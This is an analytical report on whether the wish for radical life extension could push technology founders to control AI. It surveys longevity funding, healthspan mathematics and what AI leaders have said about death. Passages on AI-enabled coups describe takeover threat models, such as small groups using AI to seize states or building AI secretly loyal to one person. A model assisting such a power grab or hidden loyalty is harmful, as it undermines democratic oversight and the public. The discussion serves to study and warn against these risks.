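# Radical life extension as a motive for technology founders to control AI

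## Why might the wish for a longer life matter to who controls AI?

Radical life extension means lengthening healthy human life well beyond the present maximum of about 120 years, by slowing ageing or repairing the damage it does. No treatment does this yet, but several technology founders pay for research towards it. *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (Max, 2026) names Larry Page of Google, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the backers. Altman also runs a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models). Scientists already use AI in ageing research. If AI turns out to be the quickest route to a much longer life, someone who wants that life might have a reason to control the AI.

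The argument starts from the diminishing marginal utility of money, meaning that each extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption, an extra dollar is worth 100,000 times less to someone with $10 billion than to someone with $100,000. A billionaire who risked prison or death to seize power purely for a larger fortune would therefore be risking far more than they could gain.

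No amount of money can currently buy fifty extra years of life. The longest verified life is still Jeanne Calment's 122 years, according to *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*. One of the best-funded approaches to extending life further is cellular reprogramming, which switches on certain genes to return old cells to a younger state. Its first human trial began only in April 2026. Max reports that in this phase, 12 people with glaucoma will each receive a single injection, and that the only goal is to show that the treatment does no harm. Because great wealth has not satisfied the wish to live longer, that wish might motivate people who are no longer tempted by more money.

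*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a 2007 paper by Hall and Jones on health spending. They argued that as societies get richer, the value of further consumption falls quickly while the value of further years of life stays high, so they spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. This result is about whole societies, so applying it to one billionaire is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

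The premise about money is weaker than it looks, however, because it holds best for what people buy for themselves and their families. Someone who wants to reshape a country or outrank every rival can keep finding uses for resources long after their personal comfort stops improving. Nobody has ever been in a position to take over the world, so the fact that no rich person has done it is weak evidence about how many would like to. The argument can therefore show that the wish for a longer life survives when the ordinary financial motive has mostly run out, but not that it is the only motive left to the very rich.

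### Putting numbers on a longer life

Healthspan is the number of years a person lives in good health. *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* (Garmany and Terzic, 2024) found that the global gap between lifespan and healthspan grew from 8.5 years in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019. The United States had the widest gap, at 12.4 years.

Companies in the field mostly talk about healthspan. David Sinclair, the Harvard biologist who helped to invent the glaucoma treatment, told Max that such talk is "just a euphemism", since people who do not get sick do not die. He has a point, but the two goals can differ. A drug that kept everyone fit until a quick death at 90 would greatly extend healthspan, but it would not be radical life extension. *Tragedy and delight*, an ethics paper on slowing human ageing, reserves the term "radical life extension" for very large gains,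 such as a lifespan of 150 years.

How large could the gains be? The useful quantity here is the mortality hazard, the chance of dying in a given year. In real life it climbs steeply with age. Suppose instead that it stayed at a constant level *m*. The share of people still alive after *t* years would then be about e^(−*mt*), and average remaining life would be 1/*m*. Bostrom puts the hazard for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05 to 0.08 per cent a year. Taking 0.0007 as a middle value:

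1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

Individual lifespans would vary widely around this average. At that hazard, about 7 per cent of people would die within the first century, and half within about 990 years. The average itself would be 1,250 years at the highest hazard in Bostrom's range and 2,000 at the lowest.

Nobody has shown that medicine could keep a person's risk of death at the level of a 20-year-old's. Bostrom assumes that it could with the help of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and uses the 1,400-year figure in a model of when to launch such a system. The figure is best read as the average remaining life people could have if everything works, compared with the 40 years he assumes for today.

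A person alive now would not need the finished therapy to have a chance at a radically longer life. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy per year that passes. de Grey (2004) explained the mechanism in *Escape Velocity*. At the ages when most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by roughly 10 per cent with each extra year of age. If medicine cut that risk at every age by about 10 per cent a year, a person would grow a year older and face the same risk as before. With faster cuts, remaining life expectancy would rise as the person aged. Early therapies might add only 20 years or so, but researchers could use that time to develop better ones.

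Current progress is nowhere near escape velocity, which would require life expectancy to rise by at least one year per calendar year. Garmany and Terzic found that it rose by an average of 0.29 years per calendar year between 2000 and 2019, and *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* reports that gains have slowed and that mortality trends in Western Europe are a particular concern. Rwanda did gain 1.1 years per calendar year over the same two decades, but that is life expectancy at birth, which can rise because fewer children die. Such a gain does little for someone who is already 60.

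### Five wants

"Wanting to live much longer" covers at least five separate wants, and people who discuss the motives of founders often run them together.

A person may want a life-extending therapy to exist, and that wish is fulfilled whoever discovers it, including a rival company or a public university. They can also want it entirely for their grandchildren.

Wanting the therapy to come soon is more personal, because a discovery made after your death can't help you. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*, an essay on technology figures such as Ray Kurzweil, finds that when these people talk about new medicine, they are concerned more with the meaning of their lives than with money, and that their difficulty is that they may die before the technology arrives. Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, the 66-year-old founding scientist of the anti-ageing company Altos Labs, told Max his guess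 was that reversing any of the main features of ageing might take 30 years, and he did not expect to live to see it. Escape velocity would make this worry stronger. De Grey calculated that, if mortality kept falling by 10 per cent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. A short delay could therefore matter enormously to someone barely young enough to benefit, and hardly at all to a healthy 25-year-old.

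The person also wants access to the therapy once it exists. Price, rationing or a legal ban could prevent this. For most medicines, people rely on market access, meaning they buy the treatment or get it through insurance or a public health system, without controlling the AI that helped to find it.

Some people might want to get the therapy before others, or to have it while others go without. Wanting it first is often innocent, since an old or ill person wants early access for the same reason they want faster research. Wanting others to go without is stranger, and wide distribution would defeat that wish. Acting on it would also be dangerous. De Grey warned that if rejuvenation therapies were as restricted as AIDS drugs were in 2004, the result would be large-scale violence.

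Lastly, a person who expects a long life will want to keep it safe. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* discusses "medical immortality", in which neither disease nor age can kill a person but other people still can. Safety would then matter more than it does now, because the same danger would take away many more years. If war or assassination added a one-in-a-thousand risk of death each year, someone with 40 years of expected life would lose about a year and a half of it, while someone with 1,400 years would lose more than 800, assuming a constant hazard in both cases.

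A very long life also gives a rich person more reason to protect a fortune. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on wealth after advanced AI, raises the possibility that owners of AI shares could stay super-rich forever, "possibly literally if immortality is solved". A long life is a weaker reason to enlarge a fortune, because $10 billion spread over 1,400 years comes to about $7 million a year even with no investment return.

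### Four kinds of control

The phrase "controlling AI" is just as loose. In its mildest sense, it means leading an AI company. A chief executive chooses whom to hire, how to raise money and when to release a model, and answers to a board, investors and the law.

A narrower kind of control is directing what a company's AI works on, for instance by giving more computing power to biology and less to writing software. Chief executives can do this, and anyone who pays for the work, including governments and drug companies, can do it to some extent.

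Restricting who may use the AI is a further step, and there can be good reasons for it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the Oxford research group Forethought, recommends keeping the most dangerous capabilities, such as weapons research, away from the general public. It also warns that executives could exempt themselves from the limits they set for others, leaving a tiny group with far stronger AI than everyone else.

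The extreme case is a power grab, in which someone uses advanced AI to take or keep power illegitimately. Forethought uses the term "AI-enabled coup" for cases where a small group, or even one person, uses AI to seize control of a state. The term covers takeovers using military AI, more conventional coups, and the gradual dismantling of checks on a leader's power. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coup leaders have always needed.

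One kind of control can lead to another. A person who already runs an AI company is better placed than most to restrict the use of AI, and Forethought counts the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup. But being well placed to do these things is not a motive for doing them. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, distinguished in an interview with 80,000 Hours between control over how AI is used and control over how it is built, which includes the power to make AI systems secretly loyal to one person. Finding a treatment for ageing requires someone to use AI on biology, but it doesn't require AI that is loyal to one person. The wish for a therapy could therefore explain why a founder would run an AI company or apply its models to medicine without explaining why they would stage a coup.

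The wish for a longer life gives a founder reason to seek a particular kind of control over AI only if having that control would improve their chances of living longer beyond what they would have as a rich customer or investor. The improvement must also be large enough to outweigh the dangers of seeking control. The wish alone is not enough, even if AI could help to fulfill it, since millions of people who will never run anything are in the same position. Paying for longevity research is decent evidence that a founder wants therapies to exist, perhaps soon, but not that the founder wants to keep them from others or to seize power.

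## Which technology founders have paid for longevity research, and how much?

Technology founders have paid for research on ageing since the late 1990s, in sums from a few million dollars to several billion. The table lists the main cases. For some of the largest, the total that the company raised is public, but the amount that came from the founder is not.

| Funder | Recipient | Money and date | Stated aim | Has the funder confirmed it? |
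|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Retro Biosciences | $180 million, 2021 | Ten more years of healthy life | Yes, in 2023 |
| Jeff Bezos (Amazon) | Altos Labs | Unknown share of $3 billion, 2022 | Reversing disease by rejuvenating cells | No |
| Yuri Milner (technology investor) | Altos Labs | Unknown share of the same $3 billion | As above | Journalists confirmed a stake held through a foundation |
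| Larry Page, through Google | Calico | At least $3.5 billion from all sources, 2013 to January 2025 | Understanding ageing and treating its diseases | Yes, but as company money |
| Brian Armstrong (Coinbase) | NewLimit | $110 million together with Blake Byers, from 2021 | Radically longer healthspan | Yes |
| Peter Thiel (PayPal, Palantir) | Methuselah Foundation; NewLimit, through a venture fund | About $3.5 million pledged in 2006; unknown share of $435 million in 2026 | Longer healthy life | Yes |
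| Larry Ellison (Oracle) | Ellison Medical Foundation | Several hundred million dollars, late 1990s to 2013 | Basic research on ageing | Yes |
| Bryan Johnson (Braintree) | His own treatment | More than $2 million in early 2023 | Keeping his own body young | Yes |

### Who paid for what

Altman's investment is the best documented. Retro announced its $180 million in April 2022 without saying where the money came from. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that Altman had provided all of it, making it one of the largest investments by an individual in a longevity startup. Altman told the magazine that he had also put $375 million into Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company. *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him as saying "I basically just took all my liquid net worth" and split it between the two companies. On those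 figures, about a third of it went to Retro.

Altman is also closely involved in Retro. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, the company's board consists only of Altman and the chief executive, Joe Betts-LaCroix, who meets Altman weekly to report progress and hear suggestions.

It is less clear whether Altman has invested more since. In January 2025 Retro was trying to raise $1 billion, and Greenfield (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman-backed AI biotech announces $1 billion for its lofty goal* that some of it would come from him. That detail came from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman reportedly backs $1B round for AI healthcare startup Retro Biosciences* (2025). In *Next Phase* (2026), Retro Biosciences announced the "initial close" of a round led by 4P Capital, at a pre-money valuation (the agreed worth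 of the company before the new money arrives) of $1.8 billion. It did not disclose the amount raised or mention Altman. At that valuation, a 10% stake would be worth $180 million, the amount he originally invested.

Altos Labs raised far more money and has been less open about its source. It launched in early 2022 with $3 billion, as Fierce Biotech's *Altos bursts out of stealth with $3B, a dream team C-suite* reported. A few months earlier, MIT Technology Review (2021) wrote that some people briefed by the company understood Bezos to be an investor, but the magazine could not confirm his stake, and his investment office did not reply. Altos would not confirm it either, according to The Economist's *A $3bn bet on finding the fountain of youth*. Some later profiles name Bezos as a backer without qualification but offer no new evidence. He had earlier invested in another anti-ageing company,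 Unity Biotechnology, which press reports have also linked to Thiel.

Milner's funding is better established. MIT Technology Review confirmed that he and his wife Julia had invested in Altos through a foundation, and The Economist counts him among Altos's founders. People familiar with the company's origins said his interest began as philanthropy. A non-profit he sponsored gave several longevity researchers grants of $1 million a year for three years, and in 2021 the idea emerged of a well-funded company that could move faster.

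Page announced Calico in 2013, when he was Google's chief executive. It is now a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Contrary Research reports that it had received at least $3.5 billion by January 2025. None of that money was Page's own, although it is often described as his bet on longevity. The drug company AbbVie, Calico's partner, committed about half of it. Page did decide that a search and advertising company should study ageing, which suggests that the subject mattered to him.

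Armstrong sold 2 per cent of his holding in Coinbase to help pay for NewLimit, as Fortune (2023) reported. He and Blake Byers, a biotechnology investor, committed $110 million between them. Contrary Research lists the later rounds:

- $40 million in May 2023
- $130 million in May 2025, at a valuation of $810 million
- $45 million in October 2025, at $1.6 billion
- $435 million in June 2026, at $3.1 billion

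These rounds and the founders' commitment add up to $760 million, but Contrary Research puts the company's total funding at $682 million. Either Armstrong and Byers have not yet paid everything they promised, or the total omits some of it.

Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, led NewLimit's 2026 round. The other investors included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Thrive Capital, and the venture arm of the drug company Eli Lilly, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised NewLimit. The deal is weak evidence of Thiel's own wishes, because a venture fund mostly invests other people's money and owes those people a return. His gift to the Methuselah Foundation is stronger evidence, because the foundation is a charity and a donor could not have expected to profit from it. Aubrey de Grey, who described longevity escape velocity, co-founded the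 foundation.

Ellison probably gave more to university research on ageing than any other technology founder. His foundation made grants to biologists for about fifteen years, then stopped funding new work on ageing in 2013, when he was 69, and later turned to other causes. If his main aim had been to lengthen his own life, the research would probably have seemed more urgent to him by that age. He may have concluded that basic research would not produce results in time to help him, or he may have found something he cared about more.

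Johnson, who made his fortune by selling the payments company Braintree, is the only person here who openly spends on his own body. Prakash reported in March 2023 that Johnson had spent over $2 million since the start of that year on medicines and treatments meant to keep him looking 18. His company, Blueprint, sells supplements and other health products to consumers, whereas Altos and Retro are trying to develop new drugs.

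### The "moonshot" billionaires

UBS (2026), the Swiss bank, identified 440 "moonshot billionaires", 13.3 per cent of the world's billionaires, who together hold $5.6 trillion, or 28.4 per cent of billionaire wealth. To qualify, a billionaire must put a good deal of money, time and skill into bold projects that could change the world but may well fail.

This group is much broader than the news coverage suggested. Gioino (2026), in *‘Some of today’s billionaires seemingly want to live forever’*, introduced them in a headline as 440 billionaires "betting on longevity and AI". The category also includes climate and energy technology, robotics, space, financial technology, food and advanced materials, and even the longevity heading covers the rest of biotechnology, so some of the 440 may have no interest in longevity. AI accounts for nearly 40 per cent of the group's wealth, and UBS does not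 give a figure for longevity alone.

The $5.6 trillion is the group's total wealth, and they have spent only a small fraction of it on research into ageing. Altos, Calico, NewLimit and Retro have together disclosed a little over $7 billion in funding, equal to about 0.13 per cent of that wealth. Much of the funding came from drug companies and venture funds.

The quotation in Gioino's headline comes from Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. He told UBS that longevity research is "easily funded" because some billionaires seem to want to live forever and can afford to lose the money if the venture fails. It is easy to accept that they can afford the loss, but their wish to live forever is Mokyr's impression. He qualified it with "seemingly" and did not interview the billionaires about it.

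UBS asked only 111 billionaires, all its own clients, about their moonshot investments. Nearly three-quarters planned to increase these investments over the next 15 years. The reasons they cited most were long-term value creation, support for breakthrough innovation, a lasting impact on future generations, and tackling major social or environmental problems. They also ranked longevity and biotechnology third among the expected drivers of wealth creation and social benefit, behind AI and robotics. These answers suggest that they see longevity as one promising investment among several. However, clients may be reluctant to tell their bank that they fear death, and the questions covered all kinds of moonshots together.

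### How much is that to them?

The sums are small relative to the richest funders' wealth. MIT Technology Review cited 2021 estimates that put Bezos's fortune at about $200 billion and Milner's at $4.8 billion. Funding all of Altos would have cost Bezos 1.5 per cent of his wealth but Milner more than 60 per cent, so Milner almost certainly paid only a small part of it. Altman is the exception, because he committed a large share of the money available to him.

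Spending on AI is far larger. Alphabet's capital investment in 2025 was about $91 billion, most of it for servers and data centres. Not all of that was for AI, but everything Calico had received in more than eleven years would have covered only about two weeks of it. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years, a rate at which his investment in Retro equals about nine hours of spending.

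Comparisons like these exaggerate the difference in how much founders care, because AI companies expect revenue from almost every industry and data centres can use money very quickly. Ageing research may not be able to. Alejandro Ocampo, a biologist who worked on some of the first experiments in partial reprogramming (which stops before a cell loses its identity), told MIT Technology Review in 2021 that he worried about too much money arriving too soon. He said there were as many reprogramming companies as published papers on reprogramming inside living animals. Betts-LaCroix thinks his own company, Retro, has plenty of room to grow. It employed just over 60 people in May 2026, and he thinks it would need 10,000 to 20,000 at full capacity.

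Even a very rich person would struggle to pay for all of this alone. Contrary Research cites estimates that a single new drug can cost as much as $6.1 billion to develop, about 34 times what Altman put into Retro. Retro co-founder Sheng Ding has said that Altman will not be able to fund the whole effort.

The Saudi government has also announced a foundation intended to spend up to $1 billion a year on the biology of ageing. At that rate, it would give away more in four years than the total funding Altos, NewLimit and Retro have disclosed.

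### Who is on both lists?

Of the eight people in the table, only Altman and Page have a leading or controlling position at a frontier AI developer.

Altman runs OpenAI but does not control it as a majority shareholder would. Its board dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him only after most of the staff threatened to leave. Page no longer manages Google, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and Calico, so no one could take either company away from them. Brin's medical giving has gone mainly to Parkinson's disease.

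Bezos does not clearly belong among the founders who both fund longevity research and control a leading AI company. His stake in Altos is still unconfirmed. He chairs Amazon, which trains its own AI models and is a large investor in Anthropic, but he owns only a minority of Amazon's shares. In November 2025 he also became co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, a startup that applies AI to engineering and manufacturing. It reportedly began with $6.2 billion, about twice what Altos had at its launch, but it is not among the companies that train the most capable general models.

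Armstrong, Thiel, Milner, Johnson and Ellison do not lead or control a frontier AI developer, although Ellison's company Oracle plays an important role in the industry by renting data centres to OpenAI. Some smaller backers of longevity companies have closer ties to frontier developers, but their positions do not give them control of one. Friedman and Gross, who invested in NewLimit, joined Meta's AI division in 2025, and Eric Schmidt, another NewLimit investor, used to run Google.

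Starting with the people who control AI companies gives a similar picture. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and pays for a great deal of biology through Biohub, the research organisation he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan. In October 2026 Biohub (2026) and its partners, including two US government agencies, committed nearly $2 billion to collecting data for AI models that predict and treat disease. Curing diseases would lengthen many lives, but the programme does not set out to slow ageing. The same is true of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's AI drug-design company, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). Counting either as longevity spending would greatly overstate the overlap between the people who fund longevity research and those who control AI.

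Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX absorbed his AI developer xAI in 2026, are two of the most powerful people in AI. Neither has any publicly known investment in Altos, Calico, NewLimit, Retro or any other longevity company, though either could have an undisclosed holding, as the uncertainty over Bezos and Altos shows. Most of the prominent longevity funders have never tried to lead a frontier AI developer.

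That is weak evidence against the idea that people seek control of AI because they want to live longer. The sample is tiny, and hardly anyone has the money, staff and timing to build such a company, whatever they may want. The dates don't settle much either, because Altman's interest in longevity research goes back to about 2015, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman gave us ChatGPT. Now he wants us to defy death* (2023), and he co-founded OpenAI that same year.

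OpenAI built a small version of one of its models, GPT-4b micro, for designing proteins, and Retro used it to redesign the proteins that turn ordinary cells back into stem cells. A frontier developer thus applied its AI to the biology of ageing, to the benefit of a company in which its chief executive, Altman, had invested $180 million. When the work became public, OpenAI said that Altman had not been directly involved and that his outside investments do not influence its decisions. Even if one doubts this, the favour was modest, consisting of a specialised model and some staff time, which a drug company might have obtained by contract.

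NewLimit has used AI without any such connection. It trained its own system, Ambrosia, to predict which combinations of proteins will make old cells behave like young ones. By 2025 its data on one type of immune cell covered 3.6 million cells and about 6,500 combinations. Armstrong has therefore been able to apply AI to ageing by helping to start a biotechnology company, without any say over a frontier model.

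### Reading motives from investments

An investment shows that someone thought a project worth the money. It is much harder to tell why.

Profit alone would explain much of this spending. NewLimit's valuation nearly quadrupled in thirteen months, and a drug that treated even one major disease of old age could earn billions. Thrive Capital, which joined NewLimit's latest round, also led Isomorphic's and is a large investor in OpenAI, which suggests that it invests in promising technology of any kind. Altos fits this explanation less well because it told its scientists not to expect products or revenue for some time, but patient investors often accept such a delay when the potential return is large.

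The grants from Ellison and Milner and Thiel's gift to Methuselah were philanthropy. They are better evidence than a share purchase that the donor wanted the therapies to exist, because he could expect no financial return. They are still poor evidence that he wanted to use the therapies himself. Ellison's foundation, for example, paid for basic biology that might take decades to produce a treatment, if it ever did.

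The best signs that people personally want to live longer come from what they do with their own bodies. Johnson's regime is the clearest case. Prakash noted that Altman reportedly takes metformin, a diabetes drug that some people believe slows ageing. But metformin is cheap and millions of people take it, so this suggests a mild interest in staying healthy more than a consuming one. Altman's investment in Retro is large, but he put twice as much into fusion, so the size of the investment is weak evidence of a personal motive.

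Funding a biotechnology company is the ordinary way to pursue a longer life. A founder who expected to get a life-extending therapy by controlling AI would have somewhat less reason to hire biologists and build laboratories, although AI-designed treatments will still need testing in cells and people. Retro, NewLimit and Altos all intend to develop medicines for patients, and Retro and NewLimit have had to bring in outside investors, who will want those medicines to sell widely.

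## What have the leaders of AI companies said about ageing and death?

Several leaders of AI companies have said that AI could greatly lengthen human life, and most describe this as a benefit for everyone. A few have also talked about their own deaths. Elon Musk has warned that very long lives could be bad for society. Many of these remarks also help sell AI, whether or not the speakers believe them.

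### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made the most detailed prediction. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that "powerful AI" could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He expected it to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

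He argued for the doubling mainly by extending a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so a second doubling would continue the pattern. He added that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and that some turtles live for 200 years. In a footnote he granted that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing disease, but said he was willing to trust the trend.

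Amodei also discussed longevity escape velocity. Once people lived to 150, he wrote, most of those alive today might gain enough time to live as long as they want, though there was "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible". This is a hope for everyone, including himself. He wrote that benefiting personally from the new technologies would "certainly be amazing", but that people would be surprised by how it felt to see long-held ideals come true.

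In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that his father had died in 2006 of a disease that became far more curable within a few years. Such a loss would give someone reason to want faster medical research, however long they expected to live themselves.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that doubling the human lifespan was "not at all crazy" and might take only five to ten years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025). In September 2026 he said that AI could help to cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). In November he told potential investors, in a video promoting Anthropic's first public sale of shares, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be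 "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reported that some doctors said long clinical trials alone made this impossible.

The date he gave investors matches the fast timeline in his 2024 essay, in which the cures would arrive between 2031 and 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. But he had dropped many of the essay's qualifications. In the essay, he warned that some rare cancers would probably persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, neither of which fits well with "relics of the past". He also explained that he usually said little about the benefits of AI because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists, and because he thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting your own business.

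### Sam Altman and Greg Brockman

Altman has been more open about a personal interest. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026), an interview for CNN, the journalist Kara Swisher asked whether his interest in longevity came from wanting to live longer, from science fiction or from something else. He answered "kind of all of the above", but most of his explanation was about medicine. He thought slowing ageing might prevent many diseases at once, because old people get ill far more often than young people. The discovery of partial reprogramming then led him to invest in Retro.

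The longer healthspan Altman says he wants for himself falls well short of radical life extension. In October 2025 he told Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer, that he would like a long healthy life and a short final illness. He did not want to live forever, and he thought that progress "requires death and turnover and new people", according to Windows Central's *Forever seems like a long time*. He also told Swisher that Retro's treatment might keep people healthier for longer without extending their lives.

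Altman has risked his health looking for a shortcut. He told Swisher that many years ago, when GLP-1 drugs (now widely used for weight loss) were new, he had a pharmacy make some for him. The pharmacy got the dose wrong, and he injected a huge overdose and ended up in hospital. The story suggests he was impatient to try a new drug more than afraid of death.

He expects the market to spread any therapy that works. He told Swisher that everyone gets old, so there would be a mass market, and capitalism would help make the treatment cheap. He worries more about unequal access to AI, because someone with a lot of capital could put it all into AI and gain a huge advantage over everyone else. Someone with both beliefs would see little need to control AI to get the therapy.

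Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has gone much further than Altman, who thinks society needs people to die. At a Wall Street Journal technology event in November 2026, Brockman predicted significant progress in curing diseases within 12 to 18 months. He also spoke of "death becoming a choice" and said that all of this was possible, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026).

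### Elon Musk

In December 2021 Musk told a Wall Street Journal event that people rarely change their minds, so without death society might become "ossified" and new ideas might fail to take hold. His concern was partly about power. *Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that if people live too long, "there's no changing of the leadership because leadership never dies". By the same reasoning, it would be a problem if the owner of an AI company, such as Musk himself, lived for centuries.

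Musk now thinks people will live longer. In a podcast interview in January 2026, he said that humans are "pre-programmed to die" and will live longer if someone changes the program. He repeated the idea at Davos later that month. TechSpot reported his argument that some clock must be synchronising the body's 35 trillion cells, because nobody has an old left arm and a young right arm. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that researchers attribute this synchrony to several factors, including genes and hormones, so there may be no single clock to reset.

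IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Claims Living Forever Is 'Highly Likely'* reports that Musk told the Davos audience in 2026 that ways to extend life and perhaps reverse ageing were "highly likely", and then that death had "some benefit" because very long lives could lock things in place. He predicted longer lives without clearly welcoming them, and he did not withdraw his earlier warning. He has also said that he would "prefer to be dead" rather than reach 100 with dementia or as a burden to society.

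In the podcast interview, Musk said that humanoid robots would give everyone better medical care than the US president gets today. He also had a commercial interest in this prediction, because his company Tesla is developing such a robot, Optimus.

### Other leaders and founders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might end disease "within the next decade or so". He was expressing a hope for everyone, but the claim is also a selling point for Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he runs.

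In 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking asked Mark Zuckerberg which big questions in science he would like answered. Zuckerberg's reply included "What will enable us to live forever?" The following year, he and Priscilla Chan set their philanthropy the goal of curing, preventing or managing all diseases by the end of the century. Zuckerberg would then be 116, so the goal was poorly suited to extending his own life, although he has since said that AI could bring the date forward.

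Larry Page told *Time* magazine in 2013 that curing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy. That helps to explain why he wanted Google to fund a company that studied ageing itself, but it reveals little about his hopes for his own life. His co-founder Sergey Brin has a more obvious personal stake. Brin wrote on his blog in 2008 that he carries a genetic mutation that greatly raises the risk of Parkinson's disease. This gives him good reason to want a treatment for Parkinson's, whether or not he wants to live to 150.

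The strongest objections to death itself come from two founders who do not run frontier AI developers. Larry Ellison once said, "Death has never made any sense to me" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Peter Thiel wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009) that he stood against "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". He has also predicted "dramatically improved health and longevity for all" (Fortune, 2023).

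### Has anyone linked a longer life to controlling AI?

In the remarks described here, none of these people presents control of AI as a way to live longer. Several have talked about control, but for other reasons.

Altman said in 2024 that he expected a "giant power struggle" on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. In the same conversation, he said that no one person should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He later told Swisher that OpenAI would have been a government project in a well-functioning society. He does not sound like someone who wants personal control of AI, although he risks nothing by making these comments.

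In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI companies might misuse AI to seize power, and suggested that they could, for example, use their products to brainwash millions of customers. He ranked them as a threat below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He discusses much longer lives in a separate section on the side effects of rapid progress in biology. There he worries that efforts to make people smarter might also make them more "power-seeking", but he does not say this of longer lives. A month later, he said he was "somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was gathering in AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

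In his November video for investors, he came closer to connecting medical progress with control. He promised an "age of miracles" and said that the company that handles the risks of AI properly will be the one that society trusts to deliver the benefits. This is an argument for letting Anthropic lead the industry, the mildest kind of control described earlier. It also depends on public consent, and the benefits he had in mind were for humanity.

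In his 2009 essay, Thiel also wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He proposed escaping politics through the internet, outer space and settlements at sea. His plan did not involve ruling anyone or using AI, so the essay does not connect life extension with a wish to control AI.

The founders of OpenAI argued about who would control AGI. In a September 2017 email made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" of it. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship. They objected to giving one person so much power, whatever that person wanted it for. This single message from a very large court record is useful evidence of what worried two of the founders, but it reveals little about anyone's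 private reasons for wanting control.

These remarks don't link life extension to controlling AI, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has this motive. A founder who wanted to control AI in order to outlive everyone else would be unlikely to tell an interviewer. Still, anyone who attributes the motive to one of these leaders needs evidence from elsewhere.

### How much are the words worth?

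Promises of cures help AI companies attract investors and staff. They also make any rule that slows AI look as if it would let people die, which helps companies that want lenient regulation.

Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive, said that Amodei's use of such claims to sell shares reeked "of desperation", according to TechSpot. Fortune (2026) called Amodei's January essay as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a call to action, but added that this did not make him insincere. That seems fair, because Amodei made his most detailed medical predictions two years before the share sale, and he can both believe them and profit from them.

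Swisher asked Altman how he would answer people who think OpenAI's health goals are just marketing. He replied that health was probably among the three most common uses of ChatGPT, while conceding that OpenAI is not a health company and has many other goals. His reply shows that customers value ChatGPT's medical advice, but it does little to support larger promises about ageing, since a chatbot can give useful advice, such as identifying a rash, without helping anyone live longer.

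Some people in the industry may believe the promises strongly enough to act on them. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, has claimed that many AI researchers have taken up smoking because they are so sure AI will cure cancer. If true, this would be good evidence that the researchers are sincere, but the story is second-hand, and Sankar told it to ridicule them.

Leaders have a reason to understate their own wish to live longer. Swisher raised the stereotype of the Silicon Valley narcissist who hopes to live forever, and a chief executive would gain little by agreeing that it fitted them. Altman's statement that he does not want to live forever may be true, but he would have had reason to say it even if it were false.

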